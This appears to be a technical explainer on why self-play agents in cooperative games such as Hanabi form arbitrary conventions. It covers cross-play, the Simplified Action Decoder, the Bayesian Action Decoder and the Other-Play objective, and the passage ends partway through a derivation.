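# Avoiding arbitrary conventions in cooperative AI: Other-Play, the Simplified Action Decoder and k-level reasoning

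## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs (agents) learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers usually train them through self-play, in which a single learner controls every player, or several learners train side by side, and the team improves by repeatedly playing with itself. Teams trained this way can become very strong, but they also settle on arbitrary conventions, which are shared rules about what an action means or who does what, where other rules would have worked as well. Agents from different training runs often settle on different rules, so they misread each other when they play together.

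Agents trained together can lose nearly all of their score when paired with strangers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents by self-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 when paired with one another.

Most remedies change only how the agents are trained. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains each agent with a partner that sees the game under a random relabelling, for instance with two card colours swapped. K-level reasoning trains a sequence of agents, each learning to play well with the one before. Off-belief learning restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves. Researchers have compared these methods mainly in Hanabi, where players score poorly if they cannot interpret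 their partners' moves.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark for AI research. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, and so sees their partner's hand but never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card. The maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make it impossible to achieve.

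On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, names a colour or a rank, and must identify every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A player can play any card, even one they know nothing about, but if it is not the next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

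Studies differ in how they score a team that loses all three lives. The published rules give it zero. Bard and colleagues follow them, as does *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). Much of the earlier research let the team keep the points it had made, as did Hu and colleagues in their games with human players. The choice hardly matters for teams that trained together, because they rarely misread hints. Bard and colleagues found that it matters a good deal with unfamiliar partners, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.

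Information passes between the players in two ways. The first is what a hint states under the rules. After "red", the partner knows exactly which of their cards are red and which are not. Researchers call this grounded information, because it is true whatever the reason for the hint. Hints never provide enough of it, since Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game and has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank to identify.

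Players have to infer the rest from the choice of hint. Suppose a player's only red card is a 1 that can be played now, and the partner uses a token to say "red". The hint doesn't give the rank, but the partner would have little reason to point at that card unless it were playable, so the player plays it. Bard and colleagues observe that people reason like this from their first game.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, estimated how much people gain from this second route. For each of 9,017 card plays in 425 logged human games, they calculated the probability that the play would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than the average of these probabilities. The games come from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system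 of conventions, so the figure describes players who have been taught conventions. Some of the gap doesn't require an agreed code, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

### The game as a mathematical object

The standard model of such a game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No player sees the full state of the world. At each step, every player receives an observation and picks an action. The actions together move the world to a new state, and the whole team receives one reward. In Hanabi, the state includes the order of the remaining deck and both players' hands. Each player's observation leaves out their own cards, and the reward is the points scored.

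Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the model as a tuple

$$(N, S, \{A^i\}, P, \{O^i\}, \Omega, \mu_0, R, \gamma).$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $S$ the set of states, and $A^i$ and $O^i$ the actions and observations open to player $i$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, $\Omega$ determines what each player observes, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. $R$ is the shared reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. By time $t$ player $i$ has a history $h_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, \dots, o_t^i)$ of everything it has seen and done. Its policy $\pi^i$ is a rule that turns that history into probabilities over actions. The policies of all players together form a joint policy $\pi$, and its expected score is

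$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of actions the players take at time $t$. Self-play looks for the $\pi$ that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible, and $J(\pi)$ is also the self-play score.

To form a belief about the hidden state, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, a player needs both its history and an assumption about how its partner acts. For example, to get from "my partner said red" to "my card is a 1", the player must assume something about when the partner would say red. In self-play, that assumption comes from experience with one particular partner.

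### How a convention forms

Many Hanabi agents learn by Q-learning, which Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as the base of their method. The quantity $Q(s,u)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $u$ in state $s$ and then always takes the action it rates best. Training pulls each estimate towards the reward that follows plus the best estimate at the next step:

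$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u')\big].$$

In a game like Hanabi the agent cannot see $s$, so a neural network with memory computes the estimates from the history. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action. An agent that always took it would never discover that another action was better, so the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, but only during training.

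Hu and Foerster also rely on centralised training with decentralised control. During training, the agents may exchange any information, including their observations, but the finished policies must use only each player's own observations. A common approach is to train a single value for the team, the sum of the players' separate Q-values, so that both agents learn from the joint result.

Suppose the two players are Alice and Bob, and early in training Alice happens to give red hints slightly more often when Bob's second card is playable. While exploring, Bob plays his second card after one of these hints. The team scores, so both agents raise their value estimates for those actions. Alice then gives the hint more often in that situation, which makes it a better guide for Bob. As Bob responds more reliably, the hint becomes more valuable to Alice. After enough games, a red hint means "play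 your second card", whatever colour that card is. In another run, the same accident may happen with blue, or with red and the fourth card. The two teams score equally well, so $J(\pi)$ does not favour either code.

When Hu and colleagues checked how their agents responded to each possible hint, they found that one of the agents named the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Bard and colleagues describe similar differences between runs of an actor-critic learner, which trains a policy directly alongside an estimate of its value. One agent used a colour hint to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

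Separate runs of a self-play learner don't always arrive at different strategies. Bard and colleagues also trained Rainbow, a Q-learning agent, and its runs learned nearly the same strategy, which mostly used rank hints to signal that the newest card was playable. They suspect that Rainbow had few conventions to choose from because it remembered nothing beyond the last action. It also scored lower than the actor-critic agent in two-player self-play, with 20.64 points against 22.73.

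Self-play has no comparable problem in chess, Go or two-player poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all the equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) are interchangeable, so a player loses nothing if its opponent's strategy comes from a different equilibrium. In a cooperative game, two players who use different codes can fail completely, even if each code works well when both players use it.

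### Cross-play

To measure the damage, researchers train several teams separately, split them up and pair their members across teams. For two joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ in a two-player game, the cross-play score averages over who sits in which seat:

$$XP(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\big].$$

The results from more than two runs form a square matrix, with a row for each agent in the first seat and a column for each agent in the second. The diagonal cells hold the self-play scores. The other cells hold the scores for play between strangers, and their average is the method's cross-play score. If the runs differ only in the random seed that started them, the result is called inter-seed cross-play.

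An example from Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, shows how to read one. Two robots approach each other and must swerve to the same side, each to its own left or each to its own right, to avoid a crash. Take three training runs, two of which happened to settle on left, and score a safe pass 1 and a crash 0:

| First robot | Run A (left) | Run B (left) | Run C (right) |
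|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run B (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run C (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Average self-play is 1. Two of the six off-diagonal cells are 1, so average cross-play is one third. The difference of two thirds is what the robots lose by depending on a convention from training. No pair actually scores one third, though, because A and B cooperate perfectly and C fails with both. Wolski and colleagues find a similar pattern in practice, with cross-play scores that cluster at several levels, so they warn against training only a few seeds.

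In Bard and colleagues' two-player matrix, every score on the diagonal is 20 or higher. Scores drop sharply off the diagonal, and some agents score essentially nothing with any partner but their own. Hu and colleagues' 2.52 is also an average of off-diagonal scores, but their twelve agents differed in neural network architecture as well as seed, which makes the test harder. The self-play agent they later chose for games with people, because of its good cross-play, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. So separately trained agents do not always fail, and a single cross-play score is hard to interpret without knowing how the agents differed.

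The gap also appears outside Hanabi. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Overcooked V2, a set of tests based on a cooperative cooking game. Self-play agents average 172 with their own partners and 36 with agents from other runs in one kitchen, and 154 and −55 in another. In the cooperative card game Yokai, the averages are 7.5 and 1.6. As Chirra and colleagues point out, high inter-seed cross-play does not guarantee success with other kinds of partners. But a method that fails even with its own separate runs is unlikely to do better with anyone else.

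### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues posed the problem from the designers' side. Suppose several firms build agents, such as self-driving cars, that will have to interact in situations nobody can list in advance. The firms cannot train their agents together, but they can agree beforehand on a training method. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a method that lets agents trained separately with it cooperate well the first time they meet.

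Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners of any kind. Researchers usually let the agent learn something about its partners as it goes. Bard and colleagues, for instance, recommend showing it ten recorded games of its new teammates before it joins them. Playing with a human also counts, since the human did not learn by the agent's method, and Dizdarević and colleagues treat it as ad hoc play.

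An agent should act differently in ad hoc teamwork than in zero-shot coordination, as a small game shows. Two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A team trained in self-play settles on one of the nine by chance. An ad hoc agent that expects partners from self-play should therefore also pull one of the nine, for an expected reward of 1/9, or about 0.11. Such partners never pull the tenth lever, so pulling it would earn nothing. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that if both agents come from a method designed for strangers, both should pull the tenth lever, the only one unlike all the others, and earn 0.9. The best response (the policy that scores highest with a given partner) differs between the two cases even though the game is the same. The higher reward in zero-shot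 coordination depends on assuming that the stranger is cooperative and has thought about the problem in the same way, which a designer cannot always assume.

### Conventions, focal points and labels

Philosophers and economists had studied this problem in people long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the account David Lewis gave in 1969. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people handle a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it and expects the others to, and everyone prefers to follow it as long as nearly all the others do. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had been following it, and all of this must be common knowledge. The existence of an alternative makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention in this sense. The red hint that means "play your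 second card" is arbitrary in the same way, though we need not assume that two neural networks have common knowledge.

If two friends want to have dinner together at either of two equally good restaurants and can't talk beforehand, they can't work out which to choose by reasoning about payoffs, because nothing in the structure of the problem favours either one. The best-known purely rational theory of such choices tells each of them to pick at random. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people do better than this by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. When asked to choose a time and place to meet a friend in New York City without any prior contact, most respondents said noon at Grand Central Station.

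Grand Central stands out because of what both people know about New York, and that knowledge lies outside the payoffs. In the setting of Hu and colleagues, the designers agree on a learning algorithm but have no common names for the game's states, observations and actions. One agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 8, so two agents following the rule "pull the first lever" may pull different levers. Nine of the levers become indistinguishable, and only the one that pays 0.9 can still stand out, because its payoff is part of the game. With common names, the designers could write "always pull lever 1" into the algorithm, and Treutlein and colleagues argue that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid such arbitrary choices.

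Agents built on language models can use names to coordinate, because they read a description of the game in words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether that is enough. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a light without losing points. Bob earns the team 10 points for guessing the animal and loses it 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. With no agreed meaning for the light, signalling scores 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would be scored with unfamiliar partners. In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing inherently favoured either meaning, but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on"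 to mean dog and described that as the natural convention.

Newer models have done much better when they could write a policy as program code, test it and revise it. Chirra and colleagues report that, in one Overcooked V2 kitchen, policies written by Claude Opus 5 average 198 with themselves and 197 across separate runs, while self-play agents fall from 172 to 36. The Claude runs all started from the same model and the same written description, so they had much more in common than two strangers without shared labels do.

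## The Simplified Action Decoder: reading a partner's action despite exploration

Random exploration makes a partner's actions harder to interpret during training, because a random hint reveals nothing about what the partner saw or wanted. Hu and Foerster introduced the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method that removes this confusion. Other-Play was built on SAD, although SAD does not stop agents from inventing private codes.

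### What an action reveals

Let $x$ stand for one possible version of the hidden facts, such as a particular hand of cards. Before the partner acts, the agent gives $x$ a probability $B(x)$. The partner then takes action $u$. If $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the probability that the partner would take that action if $x$ were true, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$P(x \mid u) = \frac{\pi(u \mid x)\,B(x)}{\sum_{x'} \pi(u \mid x')\,B(x')}.$$

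The numerator weights each possibility by how likely it makes the action, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A possibility loses weight if the partner would probably have done something else in that case. If the partner would take the action equally often whatever the facts, $\pi(u \mid x)$ cancels out and the belief doesn't change. A hint also carries grounded information, which rules out some hands directly.

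This calculation requires the partner's policy $\pi$, which is available in self-play because the same neural network usually controls both players. Hu and Foerster don't calculate the belief explicitly, though. Their network has a memory and learns its own summary of the history, which they expect to be less accurate than an exact belief. The exact formula gives the most that an agent could learn from an action, so they use it to work out how much less the agent can learn when its partner explores.

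### How exploration blurs the belief

Suppose the partner takes its greedy action $u^*(x)$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks one of $|U|$ actions at random. Then

$$\pi(u \mid x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u^*(x) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term eliminates every possibility in which the partner would have preferred another action. The second term is the same for all possibilities, so it keeps the eliminated ones alive. Substituting this policy into Bayes' rule and collecting terms gives

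$$P(x \mid u) = w\,P^*(x \mid u) + (1-w)\,B(x), \qquad w = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,q}{(1-\epsilon)\,q + \epsilon/|U|}.$$

Here $P^*$ is the belief the agent would reach if it knew the action was greedy. Before the partner moves, $q$ is the probability that $u$ is the partner's greedy action. The weight $w$ is the probability that the partner chose the action greedily rather than at random. The agent's updated belief is a mixture of the sharp belief $P^*$ and its old belief.

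For example, take two-player Hanabi, which has 20 actions: five plays, five discards and ten hints. Suppose a card has a 10% chance of being playable, and the partner's greedy policy gives a certain hint if the card is playable and never otherwise. With 10% exploration, the partner gives the hint with probability $0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905$ if the card is playable and $0.1/20 = 0.005$ if it isn't. After the hint, the probability that the card is playable is

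$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.905}{0.1 \times 0.905 + 0.9 \times 0.005} \approx 0.95.$$

With 50% exploration, the agent's belief that the card is playable rises to only 70% after the hint, and if the partner acts entirely at random, it stays at 10%. If the agent could see that the hint was the partner's greedy action, the belief would be 100%. Exploration weakens signals about rare situations most. If the card had only a 1% chance of being playable before the hint, 10% exploration would limit the belief after it to about 65%.

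Exploration also slows learning by making hints less reliable. If a hint is right only 70% of the time, playing the card loses a life in three games out of ten, so Bob's estimate of the value of playing it rises more slowly. Alice then gets less reward for giving the hint, and they take longer to settle on what it means. Bard and colleagues dealt with this in their Rainbow agent by reducing the rate of random actions to zero over the first 1,000 training steps.

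Bard and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if partners could recognise every random action. A signal's meaning depends on all the situations in which a player uses it. When Alice tries a hint in a new situation, Bob still interprets it by the old code, so they learn little about how well a new code would work if they both adopted it. In the extreme case, neither player sends signals or pays attention to them, and neither gains anything by being the only one to start.

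### The Bayesian Action Decoder

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a method, BAD, that avoids both problems. BAD still explores at random, but all the players know which random choice it has made.

In BAD, the players track a public belief, which gives the probability of each possible hand based only on what everyone can see. They all calculate it the same way from the same information and get the same answer, so they don't have to reason about what their partner believes about their own beliefs, and so on.

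On each turn, BAD uses the public belief to choose a plan for the player about to move. The plan assigns one action to every hand the player might see across the table, and the player takes the action assigned to the hand they actually see. Everyone else knows the plan too, so when they see the action, they can rule out every hand for which the plan prescribes a different action.

BAD explores by drawing the whole plan at random, using a random seed that the players shared before the game. They all draw the same plan, so even a strange action has a clear meaning. The team can also try several changes to its code at once, which it could not do by varying one action at a time.

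The BAD agent averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi, or 23.92 when losing all three lives counts as zero. That was the best two-player result at the time for any program, learned or hand-written. Foerster and colleagues found that the agent's beliefs about the cards contained about 40% less uncertainty than beliefs based only on hints and card counts. The extra information came from conventions. For instance, after a red or yellow hint, the partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time.

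David Wu, who wrote a rival Hanabi program, studied some of the agent's games and noticed that it could also convey information by not giving a hint. If a partner's newest card was a 5 or the last copy of a useful card, the agent almost always acted at once to protect it. When the agent did anything else, the partner could usually conclude, by the same Bayesian update, that the card was safe to lose.

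BAD needs a lot of computation. A two-player game can start with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands, too many to track, so Foerster and colleagues approximated the public belief by treating the cards as independent. For each update during training, they drew thousands of possible hands and kept 3,000 that were consistent with the deck. They trained a population of 30 agents, in which weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, and the final agent took 16.3 billion training steps. They also had to build knowledge of Hanabi into the belief calculation. Hu and Foerster wanted to get the same benefit with a simpler and more general method.

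### How SAD works

SAD takes advantage of the fact that agents may share any information during training. To interpret Alice's move, Bob needs to know what she would have done without exploration, but she doesn't actually have to do it. Each turn in training goes as follows:

1. The acting agent estimates the value of each action from its own history and notes the greedy action.
2. It chooses an action to execute, which is usually the greedy action but is random with probability $\epsilon$.
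3. The game carries out only the executed action, and everyone observes the result as usual.
4. At the next step, the teammates receive the greedy action as an extra input to their networks.

Suppose Alice's greedy action is a red hint, but exploration makes her discard a card instead. The card leaves her hand, and the team finds out how well the discard works. Bob sees the discard, and his network also receives "red hint", from which he can learn something about the cards Alice saw. If he updates his belief on the greedy action $u^*$, the terms with $\epsilon$ disappear:

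$$P(x \mid u^*) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[u^*(x) = u^*]\,B(x)}{\sum_{x'} \mathbf{1}[u^*(x') = u^*]\,B(x')}.$$

In the earlier example, Bob's belief that the card is playable now goes straight to 100%, whatever the exploration rate.

After training, the agents can no longer share this extra information, but they have stopped exploring. The action Bob sees Alice take is therefore her greedy action. He copies it into the extra input, so his network receives the same kind of information as in training. This is easiest in games like Hanabi, where players can see each other's last action.

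Exploration also distorts the rewards. In the simplest form of multi-agent Q-learning, called independent Q-learning, each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. The update assumes that the agent itself will act greedily from the next step on, but it makes no such correction for the partner, whose random mistakes can make a good action look bad. SAD therefore trains the sum of the players' Q-values:

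$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_i Q^i(h^i, u^i), \qquad \max_{\mathbf{u}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_i \max_{u^i} Q^i(h^i, u^i).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ list the histories and actions of all the players. The second equation holds because each term depends on only one player's action. Training can therefore assume that the whole team acts greedily from the next step on. During play, each agent can still find its part of the best joint action from its own history alone. The summed value comes from Value Decomposition Networks, an earlier method that Hu and Foerster also tested without SAD's extra input.

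### The auxiliary task

Hu and Foerster also tried training the network to predict whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or of unknown status. During training, the learner compares these predictions with the real cards and adds the prediction error to the usual Q-learning error. They wanted to help the network extract useful facts from the partner's greedy action.

Hu and colleagues observed in their Other-Play experiments that the task also pushes agents towards using grounded information. Adding it to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. A likely reason is that the right answer depends only on the cards and the rules, so it is the same in every training run. Early on, before the agents have a code, a network can improve its predictions only by using what hints literally state and which cards have already appeared. It therefore learns to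 use that information while the team's conventions are still forming.

But the task doesn't rule out private codes. If Alice always says "red" when Bob's second card is playable, Bob can use that code to make better predictions too. Giving agents grounded information as an input doesn't prevent such codes either, because the reward doesn't require an agent to interpret its partner's actions literally. Hu and Foerster's agents already received the probabilities for each card that follow from hints and card counts, and they still formed conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that agents given such beliefs as an input would still develop conventions.

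### Results in a small game

Hu and Foerster first tested SAD in a two-step game in which each player holds one of two cards, hidden from the other. The first player takes one of three actions, and the second sees that action before choosing one of three. The reward depends on both cards and both actions. If each player always takes the middle action, the team earns 8 points without communicating. The team can earn 10 every time only if the first player uses the two outer actions to show which card they hold.

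Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points, the same as BAD. When Hu and Foerster added the greedy action as an input, the average rose to 9.97 over 100 training runs. This is good evidence that the input helps agents find a code. It tells us little about how well they would play with strangers, however, because the payoffs are not symmetric. Only one way of assigning the outer actions to the cards always earns 10. The reverse assignment earns 0 for one of the four combinations of cards, so it averages at most 7.5. Two teams that both find the best code will therefore understand each other, unlike two teams in Hanabi, which can choose between equally good codes.

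### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents with each method for each number of players, and tested each agent in 100,000 games. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the percentage of games with a perfect 25:

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (43.9%) | 23.02 (26.2%) | 21.99 (10.2%) | 20.60 (2.3%) |
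| Summed Q-values | 23.83 (45.0%) | 23.71 (41.2%) | 23.03 (23.6%) | 21.18 (2.3%) |
| SAD | 23.87 (47.9%) | 23.69 (41.1%) | 23.27 (29.4%) | 22.06 (7.2%) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 (54.4%) | 23.56 (40.8%) | 22.78 (20.8%) | 21.47 (2.9%) |

SAD also uses summed Q-values, so the effect of the greedy-action input is the difference between the second and third rows. The input gave no benefit with three players. With five players, SAD scored 0.88 points more, over three times the standard error of the difference. Hu and Foerster also report an improvement for two and four players, but the gain in average score was only about one standard error, so the evidence is much weaker. With three or four players, most of the improvement over independent Q-learning came from summing the Q-values.

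The auxiliary task clearly helped with two players, where the share of perfect games rose from 47.9% to 54.4%. It lowered the average score with three, four and five players. The loss was small with three players, but with five the share of perfect games fell from 7.2% to 2.9%. Hu and Foerster don't explain why. With five players, training runs that used the task varied less and sometimes scored higher partway through, but they ended with lower scores. Scores with three or more players were still rising when training stopped after 72 hours, so some of these differences may reflect how fast each method learns.

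There may also have been little blur for SAD to remove. Hu and Foerster ran games in 80 parallel threads, each with its own exploration rate:

$$\epsilon_i = 0.1^{\,1 + 7i/79}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 79.$$

The rates range from 10% down to one in 100 million and average about 0.7%. At that average, a partner in the earlier example would already be more than 99% sure the card was playable.

A later experiment suggests that SAD's advantage came mostly from faster learning. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained agents with a faster system that generated much more data. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with summed Q-values alone averaged 24.27, and SAD agents averaged 24.26. With three players, the scores were 24.32 and 24.24. The auxiliary task no longer raised self-play scores either, but it still improved cross-play considerably, so that improvement must come from something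 other than making the team stronger.

SAD set records for learned agents when Hu and Foerster published their results. Its best two-player agent, which used the auxiliary task, averaged 24.08 points against BAD's 23.92. BAD had a higher share of perfect games, 58.6% against 56.1%, possibly because BAD's designers had trained it under the rule that lets a team keep its points after losing all its lives.

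Hand-written conventions remained well ahead in larger teams. A program called WTFWThat averaged 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 points with three, four and five players, while the best SAD agents averaged 23.93, 23.81 and 23.01. WTFWThat uses a single hint to inform the whole team, with a trick from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hat. The player giving the hint assigns a number to each teammate's hand and encodes the sum in the choice of hint. Each teammate can see every hand but their own, so they can subtract the other numbers to recover the number for their own hand.

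Such a code is hard to reach by changing one action at a time, since it works only if everyone uses it. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may fall short because, unlike BAD, it does not explicitly explore different conventions. Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) notes that a search method called SPARTA improved on SAD's scores, and *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reports an average of 24.91 points and perfect scores in 91% of games, compared with 23.81 points and 41% for SAD's best four-player agent.

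### Why SAD does not prevent conventions

SAD makes conventions easier to learn. When Bob can see what Alice would have done had she not been exploring, he learns sooner what her actions tend to mean, and he can respond to a pattern that random exploration would otherwise still hide. But the reward is still the self-play score, which doesn't favour literal meanings or codes that another team would also find.

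In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues checked what agents knew about the cards they played. SAD agents often played cards when hints and card counts had revealed neither the colour nor the rank. They still scored highly with their own partners, so they must have been getting the information through private conventions rather than the literal meanings of hints.

Decoding actions this well can do harm when Bob plays with a stranger. His Bayesian update relies on the policy of the partner he trained with, so if the stranger uses a hint differently, Bob still becomes certain of the meaning he learned. Removing exploration noise has made him more confident in that meaning without making it correct for the new partner.

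Hu and colleagues nevertheless used SAD as the base for Other-Play, which can be added to any self-play algorithm. SAD was the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time, and they could change each agent's training partner without changing how SAD agents read actions.

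## Other-Play: training with a relabelled partner

In Other-Play, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. Conventions that depend on arbitrary labels then fail, so the agents have to learn to play without them.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduced the method with the lever game described earlier, in which nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. If all ten gave 1, strangers could only pick at random, and their expected reward would be 0.1. Lowering the reward of one lever gives strangers an option that both can recognise, even though it makes no lever more valuable.

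The expected payoffs with the odd lever in place are:

| How both players choose | With their training partner | With a stranger who uses the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the nine levers in self-play | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Pick at random from all ten | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Pull the odd lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play doesn't choose the odd lever because it maximises only the first column, where an ordinary lever scores 1 and the odd lever scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game 30 times with each method. The self-play agents scored 1 in training but could not coordinate with agents from other runs. The Other-Play agents pulled the odd lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

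### Symmetries and relabelled policies

The nine ordinary levers are interchangeable because swapping any two of them leaves the game the same. In a Dec-POMDP, a symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that never gives two things the same new label and that satisfies

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}),$$

$$\Omega(\phi(\mathbf{o}) \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = \Omega(\mathbf{o} \mid s, \mathbf{a}),$$

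$$R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = R(s, \mathbf{a})$$

for all states, joint actions and joint observations. The relabelled game then moves between states, produces observations and pays rewards exactly as the original does. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, also require $\mu_0(\phi(s)) = \mu_0(s)$, so that relabelled starting states are equally likely. The set of all symmetries is $\Phi$, which includes the relabelling that changes nothing.

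Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the centre. Flipping the room vertically is a symmetry as long as the moves "up" and "down" are swapped too. If the moves were swapped but the room was not flipped, a robot below the goal would walk away from it.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the $5! = 120$ permutations of the five colours. Swapping red and blue means swapping them in the cards, the stacks and the hints. Ranks are not interchangeable, because the deck has three 1s of each colour but only one 5, and the players must build each stack in order.

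A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does in a relabelled situation what $\pi$ did in the original one:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(h)) = \pi(a \mid h).$$

Suppose Alice hints red whenever Bob's second card is playable, and Bob responds by playing it. If $\phi$ swaps red and blue, the relabelled team uses a blue hint instead and scores just as well.

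A policy $\pi$ is symmetry-equivariant if $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every symmetry $\phi$. For example, "Hint the colour of a playable card" is equivariant because swapping the colours also swaps the hints. "Hint red if the second card is playable" gives red a special role, so it is not equivariant. Equivariance alone does not make a policy good, since an agent that acts at random also treats all colours alike.

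Treutlein and colleagues later widened Hu and colleagues' definition of a symmetry. The wider definition also applies to games in which the players have different actions or observations, and it also includes swapping the players themselves.

### The Other-Play objective

For two players, the objectives of self-play and Other-Play are

$$J_{SP}(\pi) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

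where the expectation is an average over all symmetries with equal weight. Self-play scores a policy with one particular partner, whereas Other-Play averages over every relabelled version of that partner.

A small game from Forkel and colleagues shows the difference. Two players choose at the same time and share the payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
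| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only nontrivial symmetry swaps A and B. A team that always plays A scores 2 in self-play. Under Other-Play, the partner's A becomes B half the time, so the team averages $(2 - 2)/2 = 0$. A team that always plays C scores 1 under both objectives. Self-play therefore chooses A or B, and Other-Play chooses C.

Hu and colleagues prove that the Other-Play score equals the score of two players who each draw their own relabelling at random before the game and keep to it throughout.

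1. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score: $J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2))$. The relabelled team is playing the same game under other names.
2. Combining one fixed symmetry $\phi_1$ with every symmetry in $\Phi$ produces each member of $\Phi$ exactly once, because every relabelling can be undone. If $\phi$ is equally likely to be any symmetry, then so is the combination $\phi_1 \circ \phi$, whatever $\phi_1$ is.

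Start from the definition and apply an extra random relabelling $\phi_1$ to both players, which the first fact allows:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi(\pi^2)))\big].$$

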